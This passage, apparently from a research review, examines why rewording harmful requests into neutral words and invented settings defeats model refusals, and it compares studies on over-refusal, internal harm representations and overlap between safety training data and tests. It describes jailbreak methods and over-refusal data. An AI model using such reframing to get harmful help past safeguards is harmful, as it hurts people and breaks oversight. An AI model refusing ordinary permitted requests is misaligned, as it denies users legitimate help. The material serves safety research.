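Golchin and Wetter changed the connotations of the words and the setting of the request at the same time. The paper does not include an ablation that makes one change without the other, so it cannot separate their effects. The AdvBench results cover only two of the four combinations needed for that comparison, requests with neither change and requests with both.

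| | Real-world setting | Invented setting |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming words | 3.86% | Not tested |
| Neutral words | Not tested | 87.54% |

If neutrally worded requests in a real-world setting would have succeeded 80% of the time, wording would explain nearly all of the rise. If they would have succeeded only 10% of the time, wording alone would explain about 6 points, and the other 78 would depend on the invented setting, perhaps in combination with the neutral wording. The published numbers fit both possibilities equally well. The samples in the paper suggest that the reworded requests were also much longer and more specific than the originals.

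Golchin and Wetter would probably not treat the setting as a separate factor. Under their definition, real people and institutions in a harmful request can be triggering cues, so taking the request out of the real world also removes cues. But this stretches the term from how a request is phrased to what it is about. Shared phrasing between training data and tests is a narrower problem, and it would be odd to count every effect of subject matter as evidence for it.

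*Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) examines tests of the software that approves or blocks an AI agent's actions. It states that a changed result after an edit shows reliance on a misleading shortcut only if the edit preserves the information relevant to safety. The same condition applies here. Whether a request concerns real people or characters in a game is surely relevant, because many people want help with games and stories and most of them mean no harm. A model that answers such requests more readily is using real evidence about what the user wants, although it may give that evidence too much weight.

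An attacker can still exploit that trust, and the high attack success rates show a weakness in the models whichever explanation is right. But the fix depends on the explanation. If models react to alarming words, developers should vary the vocabulary in their safety training data. If models are too trusting of fiction, new vocabulary won't help much, and they need to learn to recognize when an answer about an invented world would also work in the real one.

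Golchin and Wetter's best reply is that their rewording worked as well on StrongREJECT, which they had not used to design it, as on AdvBench, so the effect is not limited to the two tests they started from. This is good evidence that the method works widely, but it doesn't separate the effect of wording from that of setting, because the StrongREJECT requests also went through both changes. The low starting rate on StrongREJECT also partly reflects how Souly and colleagues selected its prompts.

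### Older models and little reasoning

Golchin and Wetter ran most of the models with little or no reasoning, the step in which some models work through a problem before answering. They set Gemini 3 Pro to low effort, switched reasoning off for Gemini 2.5 Flash, used the standard mode of both Claude models and chose a non-reasoning version of Grok 4. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are not reasoning models. Golchin and Wetter justify these choices by arguing that the task needs no advanced reasoning and that the underlying model is the same at every setting.

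The second point is true but doesn't help much. The meaning view relies partly on models reasoning about safety policies, and the experiment largely leaves out that defence. Reasoning may not help, and Golchin and Wetter cite earlier work in which attackers exploited it. Running the same models at high reasoning effort would have been a simple way to test whether it helps.

Several of the models are also old. Anthropic had deprecated Claude Sonnet 3.7 before the StrongREJECT runs, so Sonnet 4 took its place. The newer models did not obviously do better than the older ones. On AdvBench, the reworded requests succeeded 87% of the time against the recent GLM 5.1 and 81% against the much older GPT-4o. However, the ten models come from eight developers and differ in other ways besides age, so these results can't isolate the effect of age.

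No independent group seems to have rerun the experiment, on the same models or on later ones. The closest test on a later 2026 model is Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4.6 with less explicit requests, described in the previous section. The model scored high, but that doesn't contradict Golchin and Wetter's result, because Anthropic's rewriting seems to have been far milder.

### Rewording without an invented setting

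Three other studies are relevant to the missing comparison because they vary the wording of harmful requests but keep a real-world setting. All three find smaller effects.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*. They mainly study systems in which one model plans a task and another carries it out, but they also compare two versions of a request sent directly to a single model. One version states the abuse openly, and the other presents it as routine business or technical work. They used 30 scenarios of their own and 84 adapted from four public tests of AI agents, and ran each version three times. The models had no real tools, so the results measure willingness to help, not actual damage.

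Presenting the request as routine work raised compliance by 16.1 percentage points for both GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and by 23.7 points for a DeepSeek model. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the change was 0.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.0 to 5.6. On the 30 original scenarios alone, GPT-4o's compliance rose from 33.3% to 61.1%.

These numbers depend heavily on the judge, which was GPT-4o mini. When Liu and colleagues had other models regrade a subset of the answers, the rise for GPT-4o mini was 27 points with GPT-4o mini as the judge, 23 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and −3 with Claude Haiku 4.5. That subset had only one run per scenario for GPT-4o mini, so some of the difference may be noise. The DeepSeek result was steadier, at 13 to 16 points under all three judges.

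Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that no person checked whether each reworded request kept its harmful aim, so some models may have complied because the new text no longer read as harmful. A language model screened the 84 adapted pairs before revision and rated 74 as equivalent, 8 as partly equivalent and 2 as not equivalent. The same problem may affect Golchin and Wetter's results, although their judge compared each answer with the original purpose.

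*Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) has the tightest control over wording. The researchers took harmful requests that a model had refused, found the word in each that contributed most to the refusal, and replaced it with a synonym without harmful associations. Across eight small open models, the swap lowered the refusal rate by 8 to 23 percentage points. Wording is also associated with over-refusal. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), models refused legitimate cybersecurity requests 2.72 times as often when the requests contained terms such as "exploit".

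Refusals fell, but the measured harmfulness of the responses rose by at most 0.04 in any of the eight models. This may be partly because of how Zhang and colleagues counted refusals. They counted a response that said "I can't help with that" as a refusal even if it went on to help, so a model could drop the refusal sentence without becoming more harmful. In other cases, the model presumably gave a harmless reply where it had previously declined. A drop in refusals therefore can't be used as a measure of rising attack success.

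Swapping one word changes a request much less than rewriting it completely, and swapping every alarming word might well have a larger effect. The largest of the eight models has 27 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models are thought to have. Language models rather than people checked that the synonyms preserved the meaning. It also may not always be possible to remove every alarming word and keep the request intact. For a quarter of the harmful requests, Zhang and colleagues found no synonym that kept the meaning and lacked a harmful association. In those requests the alarming word is the name of the harm, so replacing it means either describing the harm at greater length or asking for something else.

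**Comparing prompts within AdvBench.** *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) sorted unmodified AdvBench prompts by whether they contained words from a fixed list of alarming terms, then compared refusal rates for 120 prompts of each kind. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model, refused every prompt in both groups, which could hide a modest effect because a rate can't go above 100%. SmolLM2, a small model that refuses less often, refused 66% of the prompts with alarming words and 59% of those without.

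In Golchin and Wetter's experiment, attack success on AdvBench rose from 4% to 92% for a larger model from the same Qwen2.5 family. This contrasts sharply with Kwon's result, but the comparisons differ in several ways. Kwon's two groups contain different requests, which may not be equally harmful. A prompt can also avoid every word on the list but state a harmful purpose bluntly, or contain a phrase such as "without getting caught", which Golchin and Wetter count as a cue. Kwon's result does suggest that removing the most obvious vocabulary makes little difference to small models as long as the purpose remains plain.

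### How much of the rise wording can explain

Golchin and Wetter's data alone cannot show how much of the rise is explained by wording, which could be almost none or almost all of it. A rough estimate is possible for the three models that Liu and colleagues also tested. The table shows the rise in percentage points in each study.

| Model | Golchin and Wetter, AdvBench | Golchin and Wetter, HarmBench | Liu and colleagues, no invented setting |
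|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.2 | 88.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.4 | 74.5 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7 | 82.5 | 16.1 |

On the raw figures, rewording without an invented setting produces about a third of the full rise for GPT-4o and about a fifth for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But GPT-4o already complied with a third of the openly harmful requests in Liu and colleagues' scenarios, so its rate had less room to rise. A fairer comparison uses the net share of initially unsuccessful requests that rewording turned into successes. That share was 42% for GPT-4o in Liu and colleagues' scenarios and 81% on AdvBench, which puts wording's contribution at around half. The same calculation, again with the 30 original scenarios, gives about two-fifths for GPT-4o mini and a sixth for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

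These fractions are rough because the two studies used different requests and different judges. They may be too high, because a request that resembles routine work has an innocent explanation as well as milder wording. They may also be too low if Liu and colleagues left in more triggering cues than Golchin and Wetter did. For Claude the estimate could be close to zero, because Haiku 4.5 showed no change when the setting stayed real, while Sonnet 4 gave harmful answers to 74% of StrongREJECT requests after both changes. That pattern would make sense if the invented setting caused most of the effect, but Haiku 4.5 is also the newer model and may be better trained.

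A reasonable guess is that wording alone explains between a sixth and a half of the rise in the three models that both studies tested, and possibly none of the rise in some newer models. Testing the two missing combinations of wording and setting, with the same judge and grading rule throughout, would measure how much of the rise is due to wording.

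## Whether models refuse because of the words or the meaning

Harmful requests usually contain alarming words and harmless ones usually don't, so ordinary prompts reveal little about whether a model responds to the words or the meaning. Prompts that break this pattern are more informative. Golchin and Wetter's rewording experiment used harmful requests in neutral language. Researchers can also use harmless requests in alarming language, which need no disguise and are safe to answer. With open models, they can also examine the internal computation to check whether the model represents a request as harmful before it selects a refusal.

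### How a model learns a shortcut

Imagine a safety training set of 1,000 prompts, with these invented numbers:

| | Alarming phrase | No alarming phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 475 | 25 |
| Harmless | 10 | 490 |

A model that refused whenever a prompt contained an alarming phrase would respond correctly to 475 + 490 = 965 prompts, or 96.5%. Training pushes models towards this rule. Each correction makes the right response to one prompt more likely, and also changes the response to similar prompts. Corrections from the 475 typical harmful prompts strengthen the link between alarming phrases and refusal. Once the model gets those prompts right, they produce only small further corrections, so most of the remaining pressure to respond to harm itself comes from the 35 exceptions. A large model may have already learned a good deal about harm in its initial training and use that instead, but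 the typical examples don't require it to.

The phrase rule would also score 96.5% on a test with the same proportions, and 95% on a test made only of harmful prompts. Neither score would show that the model had learned nothing about harm.

This happened in language inference, a task in which a program reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For a dataset called SNLI, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-based classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions. It should have done no better than guessing, and always choosing the most common answer scores 34.3%, but it scored 67.0%. On MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two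 test sets, where the most common answer scores about 35%.

The classifier had learned the writers' habits. Writers asked to contradict a caption often used "nobody" or "never", while those asked for a sentence that follows from the caption used more general words, such as "animal" for "dog". The instructions may have encouraged the general wording, since their example of a sentence that follows was about animals outdoors.

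Gururangan and colleagues then split the test into easy items, which the half-blind classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three leading models at the time scored 86.5% on the full SNLI test, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The overall score overstated its ability at inference. But a model that relied only on the shortcut would have failed most of the hard items, so this one had also learned something about inference.

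These models are long obsolete, but *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that datasets written by language models allow the same shortcut. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that language models tend to use similar wording. Training data and tests may therefore not be independent even when different models write them. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes training that gives less weight to examples whose wording gives away the label. Leaving out this correction lowered accuracy on SNLI by only 0.20 percentage points, so the ordinary test score barely showed whether a model had been trained to avoid the shortcut.

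The equivalent check for safety data is whether word counts alone can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *False Sense of Security* by pairing public sets of harmful prompts, including AdvBench and HarmBench, with sets of ordinary instructions and questions. Classifiers that counted words and short phrases were right 84% to 100% of the time, and usually more than 95%. The shortcut is therefore available in the kind of public data researchers use for safety work, but this test doesn't show whether models use it.

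Deleting the easy examples doesn't reliably solve the problem. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" would make the word a sign of the other two answers. They prefer to balance such words across all the answers. In safety training, harmless prompts with alarming words provide this balance.

### Harmless requests with alarming words

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to testing for over-refusal. It contains 250 safe prompts of ten types, including figures of speech, video-game questions and historical events, and 200 unsafe counterparts made by small edits. For example, a question about killing a Python process (a running computer program) became one about killing a person. People labelled each response as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal.

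| Model, tested in 2023 | Safe prompts: full refusal | Safe prompts: partial refusal | Unsafe prompts: full refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 without a system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B without a system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |

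With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in a safe context such as a video game. Röttger and colleagues attributed failures like these to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words and phrases. They suspected that words like "killing" had mostly appeared in unsafe contexts in Llama 2's safety training, but couldn't check because Meta hadn't published the data.

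The paired prompts also show that GPT-4 and Llama 2 did more than match alarming words. A rule based only on the shared words would treat both halves of a pair alike, but GPT-4 fully refused 97.5% of the unsafe prompts and 6.4% of the safe ones. Even Llama 2 in its most cautious configuration had a gap of more than 60 percentage points. Some of the gap could still come from the words that the edits changed, such as "person". Training data can't fully explain the refusals either, because removing the system prompt cut Llama 2's full refusals of safe prompts from 38% to 14% without any retraining.

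Over-refusal is now much rarer in developers' own tests. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's report, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. The refusals were mainly in sensitive areas such as chemical weapons and cybersecurity. In July 2026, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5 among the recent models that over-refuse least. But on cybersecurity coding tests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

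Refusal rates depend heavily on the prompts. Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.05% of ordinary harmless requests but 8.50% of the harmless questions to which Anthropic had added long justifications. A near-zero rate on one set therefore doesn't mean that phrasing no longer affects whether a model refuses.

**Cybersecurity.** *Defensive Refusal Bias* gives a better look at real wording, with 2,390 prompts from students defending computer networks in a sanctioned competition. Models from 2024 refused 30.5% of the prompts with terms such as "payload" and 11.2% of the rest, which is the nearly threefold gap mentioned earlier. The two groups weren't matched pairs, so the prompts with alarming terms may also have involved riskier tasks. The overall refusal rate of 12.2% implies that only about 5% of the prompts contained such terms and that these produced about an eighth of the refusals, so most refusals must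 have had some other cause.

Models refused more often when prompts included statements of permission, such as "I'm on the blue team" (21.8% against 11.6% without them). When the researchers rewrote prompts to remove these statements, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of that fall could be chance if they reran only refused prompts, because a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Still, this is more direct evidence about phrasing than the keyword comparison, because only the framing changed.

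The researchers also tried to predict which prompts models would refuse. They scored each predictor by the chance that it ranks a random refused prompt above a random answered one, so guessing scores 0.5. Alarming terms and permission statements together scored 0.572, while embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a whole text, scored 0.827. The researchers concluded that refusals follow similarity in meaning to harmful content more than they follow simple keywords. This conclusion goes a little too far, because an embedding also reflects vocabulary, topic and style. The comparison rules out a short keyword list as the main cause of refusals, but models may still rely more broadly on how prompts are written.

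**Biology.** *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design prompts. The prompts come in groups of three that set nearly the same task for different targets: an ordinary human protein, one from a dangerous germ, and one from a toxin or a tightly regulated organism. The models' refusal rates across all the prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. A high refusal rate didn't mean good judgement, since Grok 4.20 was best at separating the riskiest prompts from the benign ones but ranked only seventh for how often it refused.

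The prompts all use the same task, but they don't fully separate words from meaning. The only printed example of a high-risk prompt describes its target as a toxin and a "select agent", so the wording and the target both become more alarming, and a refusal could be a response to either.

Some refusals may also have come from outside the language model. Weidener and colleagues classified 99.8% of the Claude models' refusals under the same reason, which they think points more to standard refusal templates somewhere in Anthropic's service than to case-by-case reasoning. Anthropic uses separate classifiers to screen requests, and acknowledged in September 2026 that those protecting Claude Fable 5.1 would continue to block some harmless uses. Over-refusal in a commercial service may therefore reflect what a filter learned, which would make it weak evidence about the model.

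### Tracing refusals to the training data

To connect a refusal to training data, researchers need a model whose safety training they control. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trained open models to refuse a set of harmful requests, then had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part of each request. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about legally retrieving documents from it. They call the harmless text that remains "refusal triggers".

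They started with a version of Llama 3 whose safety training someone had undone, which refused 3.6% of the remainders. After training on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples, it refused 71.4%. GPT-4o then rewrote the remainders in three steps, each less similar to the original:

| Harmless prompt | Refusal rate after training |
|---|---|
| Original remainder | 71.4% |
| Paraphrase with the same details | 70.6% |
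| Some details removed | 64.3% |
| Only the general purpose left | 45.4% |

Paraphrasing the prompts barely changed how often the model refused them. Refusals fell substantially only when details were removed, which changes the request as well as its wording. The model seems to have learned to refuse requests about the same objects and activities as the harmful ones, however they are worded. That is broader than reacting to particular phrases, but it isn't recognizing harm, since all the prompts were harmless.

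Part of the result is indiscriminate refusal. When Xue and colleagues used ordinary instructions as the harmless examples, the trained Llama 3 model refused 96% of school mathematics problems, so it hadn't learned much about filing cabinets in particular.

The more convincing evidence comes from changing the harmless half of the training data. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 ordinary instructions with 248 harmless examples based on the remainders. Refusals of mathematics problems fell to 1%, and refusals on OR-Bench, a test of harmless prompts that look risky, fell from 99.9% to 59.2%, but attack success on one set of harmful prompts rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. The harmful examples stayed the same, so these changes came from the harmless ones. The shortcut account predicts this result, although the models were small and their training was much simpler than that of commercial models.

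*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracks how refusal spreads during training. Two models with seven and eight billion parameters came to resist more than 90% of harmful prompts, but their refusal rate on harmless prompts that only looked toxic rose above 20%. In the early and middle stages of training, the probability of refusing even normal prompts reached about 10%. The paper's explanation is that training on one prompt changes the response to another in proportion to how similar the model's internal calculations are for the two prompts.

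Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, give a formula for this effect. Take a harmless prompt, and let m be the log probability of a refusal minus the log probability of a helpful answer. One small training step on harmful prompts changes m by roughly

change in m ≈ η · ⟨g_refuse − g_help, ḡ⟩

η is the step size. A gradient lists how training on an example would adjust each of the model's parameters. ḡ is the average gradient for the harmful prompts, and g_refuse and g_help are the gradients for training the model to refuse or to help with the harmless prompt. The angle brackets measure how much two gradients point the same way. If learning to refuse the harmful prompts adjusts the parameters in much the same way as learning to refuse the harmless one, m rises and refusal spreads to the harmless prompt.

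Chen and colleagues found that, in a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, ḡ was closer to g_refuse than to g_help for harmless prompts that looked risky, even though the training data correctly labelled these prompts as ones to answer. Correct labels alone may therefore not prevent over-refusal, because the many similar corrections from harmful examples can outweigh them.

### Whether models register harm separately from refusal

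A model may refuse a harmless request without mistaking it for a harmful one. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers at every layer of its calculations. Researchers can compare these numbers across prompts.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, measured the model's internal activations at two points in the input. One was the last token of the user's request. The other came after the markers that chat software adds to signal that it is the model's turn. At each point, they calculated one average for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for requests that the model had handled wrongly.

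At the end of the request, the models' internal representations of wrongly refused XSTest prompts were closer to the average for harmless requests. After the markers, they were closer to the average for refused requests. Harmful requests that the models wrongly answered showed the reverse pattern. The three models (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, each with seven or eight billion parameters) therefore seemed to represent harmfulness first and refusal afterwards, and the two didn't always match.

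Zhao and colleagues tested the distinction by altering the models' internal numbers directly. They added a question to harmless requests asking whether the request could cause harm, to which the model should reply "No". Qwen2 began to reply "Certainly" when they pushed its numbers in the direction of harm, but generally kept to "No" when they pushed them in the direction of refusal. So the harm direction changed the model's stated judgement, whereas the refusal direction mostly made it more inclined to say no. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, pushing towards harm also produced far fewer refusals than pushing towards refusal. These results are stronger evidence than the averages alone, but they don't show how much the models rely on the harm direction in normal use.

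The internal sign of harm correctly marked as harmless 79% to 100% of the harmless prompts that the models had refused. Among harmful prompts that they had answered, it correctly marked 94% as harmful in Llama 2, but only 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen2. The evidence that models internally represent a request as harmless while refusing it is therefore decent for all three, but the evidence that they represent a request as harmful while answering it is solid only for Llama 2.

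A simpler experiment in the same paper shows that refusal can depend on form. When Zhao and colleagues kept the requests the same but left out the markers after them, Llama 3's refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 96% to 59%.

Wang and colleagues give reason to doubt this approach. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal numbers, to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on prompts like those in their training data. They then replaced the harmful content with harmless content but kept the sentence structure, so a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe for a Llama 3.1 model labelled about four-fifths of the harmless versions of AdvBench prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o paraphrased these harmless prompts into a different structure, the probe got 96% right, which suggests that it had learned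 the sentence patterns of AdvBench.

The same problem could affect Zhao and colleagues' averages, because their harmful and harmless prompts also came from different datasets. XSTest is a useful check because its safe prompts contain alarming words. Zhao and colleagues' method wrongly marked at most about a fifth of the refused XSTest prompts as harmful, while Wang and colleagues' probes did so for 40% to 80% of the safe prompts. The studies used different models, took their readings at different points and built their classifiers differently, so it isn't clear what explains the gap. Even if a probe fails because it found something easier to use, the model may still represent harm.

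Chen and colleagues' results suggest how a model might lose a distinction it had already made. In their Llama 2 model, harmful prompts and prompts that only looked risky formed separate groups at layer 13, but overlapped more and more in later layers. The evidence comes from two-dimensional plots of data with thousands of dimensions, and groups that overlap in such a plot can still be separate in the full data.

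### Refusals that survive a change of wording

The most direct evidence of stable refusals in a recent commercial model is still Anthropic's result for Claude Opus 4.6 with less explicit requests.

Weidener and colleagues varied the system prompt instead of the request. Across four alternative versions, tested on a subset of 36 prompts, the refusal rates of two Claude models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of three models from other developers changed by 26.7 to 86.7 points. Those three evidently responded to much more than the content of the request. A filter that ignores the system prompt would also produce the Claude models' stability, which is roughly how Weidener and colleagues explain it, so the stability doesn't by itself show that these models refuse because of a request's meaning.

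A model that refuses a request however it is worded may not be responding to its meaning, since a model that refuses everything would do the same. Xue and colleagues' model refused paraphrases as often as the originals, although all of these requests were harmless. Consistent refusal across paraphrases is evidence that a model responds to meaning only if the same model also answers harmless requests on the same subject.

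Translation should be a good test, because it replaces every word and keeps the meaning. The evidence here is less favourable to the view that models refuse because of the meaning. Beyer and colleagues cite research indicating that safety training is language-specific and needs separate data for each language. Models' weaker grasp of some languages could explain part of this, but a model that understands a request well enough to answer it in Polish should presumably understand it well enough to refuse.

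### How both accounts can be true

The wording view and the meaning view compete only if a refusal has a single cause. Suppose instead that harm and alarming words each make refusal more likely:

log-odds of refusal = b + h · (1 if harmful) + w · (1 if alarming words)

Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance of refusal, and higher values mean a greater chance. The number b is the model's general tendency to refuse, h is the effect of harm, and w is the effect of words. The table compares two invented models. Model D has b = −4, h = 5 and w = 3, and Model E has b = −8, h = 9 and w = 3.

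| Request | Model D refuses | Model E refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, ordinary words | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| Harmless, alarming words | 26.9% | 0.7% |
| Harmful, neutral words | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Harmful, alarming words | 98.2% | 98.2% |

Both models recognise harm perfectly, and harm affects their refusals more than words do. Yet their refusal rate on harmful requests falls by 25 percentage points when the alarming words are removed. Model D would obviously over-refuse, as Llama 2 did in 2023. Model E would pass an over-refusal test with almost no errors, and its weakness would show up only on harmful requests in neutral words. Very low over-refusal in the newest models therefore doesn't establish that their refusals are independent of phrasing. Röttger and colleagues similarly warn that passing XSTest does not prove a general strength, although failing it reveals a weakness.

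A mixture like this fits the evidence on small open models better than either view alone. These models treat safe and unsafe prompts differently even when the prompts share vocabulary, and they probably represent harm internally, but their refusals also shift with chat markers and with the harmless examples in their training data. For the largest commercial models, outsiders can observe only behaviour, and the balance between h and w is unknown. Over-refusal has fallen sharply since 2023, so the balance has probably moved towards meaning, but a lower b could also explain the fall.

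Phrasing can also affect whether a model detects harm, an effect the formula above leaves out. Zhao and colleagues found that models internally represented some persuasively worded harmful requests as harmless. Golchin and Wetter recorded only the answers to their reworded requests, so their results can't show whether the models failed to detect the harm or detected it and complied anyway. Researchers could test this on one of the ten models, which belongs to the open Qwen2.5 family, by measuring its internal activations on the original and reworded requests.

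## Whether developers' training data and tests share wording

Researchers have measured how much the prompts in public safety tests repeat one another and how many of those prompts also appear in public training data. They have measured shared style much less. Outsiders rely almost entirely on inference to learn about the data inside closed companies.

### Repetition within the public tests

Golchin and Wetter counted the most frequent words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench. Some of the triggering cues they found, such as "steal", sound bad in any context, while others, such as "commit", sound bad only with certain other words, as in "commit insider trading".

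Before counting phrases, the researchers removed words that instruct the model, including "write", "generate", "create" and "develop". This made the lists easier to read, but it also hid repeated openings such as "Write a tutorial on how to", which a model could use as a shortcut just as easily as an alarming phrase. The phrase counts also lack a comparison set. Any collection of requests for help with identity theft will contain the words "identity theft", so frequent cues alone don't show that the wording is unnatural.

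The duplication figures do come with a comparison. Golchin and Wetter used a small public model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then compared every pair of prompts by cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results, and |a| is the square root of a · a. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but in an example with two, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. Subject, vocabulary and sentence form all affect this single number, so a high score doesn't show which of the three the prompts share.

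By this measure, only about 11% of AdvBench's prompts are unique at 0.85, far fewer than in an equally large set of school mathematics problems. Even at 0.99, where only almost exact copies count, more than 11% of AdvBench's prompts have a match. HarmBench is a closer comparison than the mathematics problems, which describe all sorts of situations, because its prompts all ask for something harmful, as AdvBench's do. Since 84% of HarmBench's prompts are unique at 0.85, the extreme repetition is mostly a fault of AdvBench, not a general property of safety tests.

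Repetition makes a score less precise than it looks. The usual 95% margin of error for a refusal rate p, measured on n independent prompts, is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At 95% refusal, this gives ±1.9 percentage points for AdvBench's 520 prompts and ±3.0 points for the 207 left after Golchin and Wetter removed near-copies, using a threshold of 0.9. If a model always treated near-copies alike, the margin for the full set would be at least ±3.0 points. It would probably be larger, because some groups of near-copies contain many more prompts than others and so affect the score more.

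All of this concerns how similar the test prompts are to each other, not how similar they are to training data. Prompts in a repetitive test may be unlike anything in a model's training data, and 500 completely different prompts could all appear there word for word.

### Test prompts in public training data

*Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports one of the more detailed comparisons of training data and tests. The institute is a non-profit laboratory that publishes its training data.

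The Tulu team looked for runs of eight tokens that appeared in both a test prompt and a training prompt. They counted a test prompt as overlapping if such runs, all from the same training prompt, covered more than half of it. They considered a training dataset contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of any test. The table shows the share of each safety test that they found in four public datasets. A dash means the team listed no overlap above 5%.

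| Public dataset | Do-Anything-Now | JailbreakTrigger | HarmBench | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M (chat logs) | 90.3% | 75.0% | 9.4% | – |
| WildChat, GPT-4 part (chat logs) | 54.0% | 9.0% | – | – |
| WildGuardMix (safety data) | 39.7% | 19.0% | – | – |
| WildJailbreak (safety data) | – | – | 6.3% | 8.2% |

Do-Anything-Now and JailbreakTrigger are tests made of jailbreak prompts. They probably overlap so much with chat logs because users paste in jailbreaks that circulate online, and test writers collect the same ones. The team left LMSYS-Chat-1M out of the training data and removed the matching prompts from the other three datasets, which shrank those three by only 0.7% to 5.4%. Copied test prompts are therefore common in public data, but a developer who looks for them can remove them without losing much data.

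The check would miss most other kinds of overlap. In the library example from the first section, the requests about *The Tin Orchard* and *Harbour Nine* share at most four consecutive words, so one could stay in the training data when the other is in the test. The paraphrase of the *Tin Orchard* request could also stay in.

The Tulu team also tried embeddings, which can in principle catch paraphrases, but went back to matching runs of tokens because they found it hard to tell real paraphrases from "mere distributional similarity". Such similarity gets in the way of finding leaked test items, but it includes the shared style that could inflate a safety score, and the published check does not measure it.

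The clean-up rule may even have favoured training data that resembled the tests. When a dataset overlapped with a test that the team used during development, they dropped the whole dataset if the model did about as well without it. If dropping it lowered the scores, they removed only the matching prompts. This is a sensible way to build a good model, but it means that an overlapping dataset stayed in the mixture only if it helped the model's scores on those development tests.

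### Training data and tests from the same project

Some of Tulu 3's safety training data and safety tests come from the same two projects. Its pool of training prompts included 50,000 from WildJailbreak and 50,000 from WildGuardMix, and its safety tests included WildGuardTest and a WildJailbreak test set. After the first stage of fine-tuning, the eight-billion-parameter model averaged 93.1 out of 100 on six safety tests, compared with 75.2 for Meta's own tuned version of the same base model. When the team left out the safety data, Tulu 3's average fell to 74.7. The safety data clearly produced the gain, but the comparison can't show how much came from better judgement and how much from familiarity with the way these projects write prompts.

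Other researchers use the same datasets in similar ways. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) uses WildJailbreak's plain requests as starting points for attacks during training and the dataset's jailbreak prompts for testing. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a model that screens prompts for attacks. The model's training data draws on WildGuardMix, and the paper acknowledges that the portion of WildGuardMix set aside for testing is therefore not an independent check.

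Before training, the HiveTraceGuard-Pro team removed training examples that resembled their own four internal tests, but they did not do the same for public tests. They later found that 21.3% of the 1,964 prompts in one public test, Aegis-2.0, overlapped with the training data, including 176 word-for-word copies. For a Russian test of prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to take over a model), the figure was 27.1%. Measured overlap depends heavily on the matching rule. The team replaced an earlier rule, based on runs of four characters, because it would have removed 92% to 96% of the candidate training examples.

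One team may also use a dataset as a test while another uses it for training. Röttger and colleagues reviewed model releases and found that three developers had reported results on RealToxicityPrompts, which tests whether a model continues text openings offensively. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) used the same dataset as a source of safety-related training text in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They also took training text from BeaverTails, a set of harmful questions and answers, and found that it overlapped with BeaverTails prompts in their evaluation. They labelled that test as contaminated and repeated the analysis without the overlapping prompts.

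The supply of public data makes this overlap more likely. Of the 144 datasets that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, 112 were made only for evaluation, and just six consisted of good example conversations made specifically for training. A team looking for many harmful prompts to train on will mostly find tests.

### How much difference shared style makes

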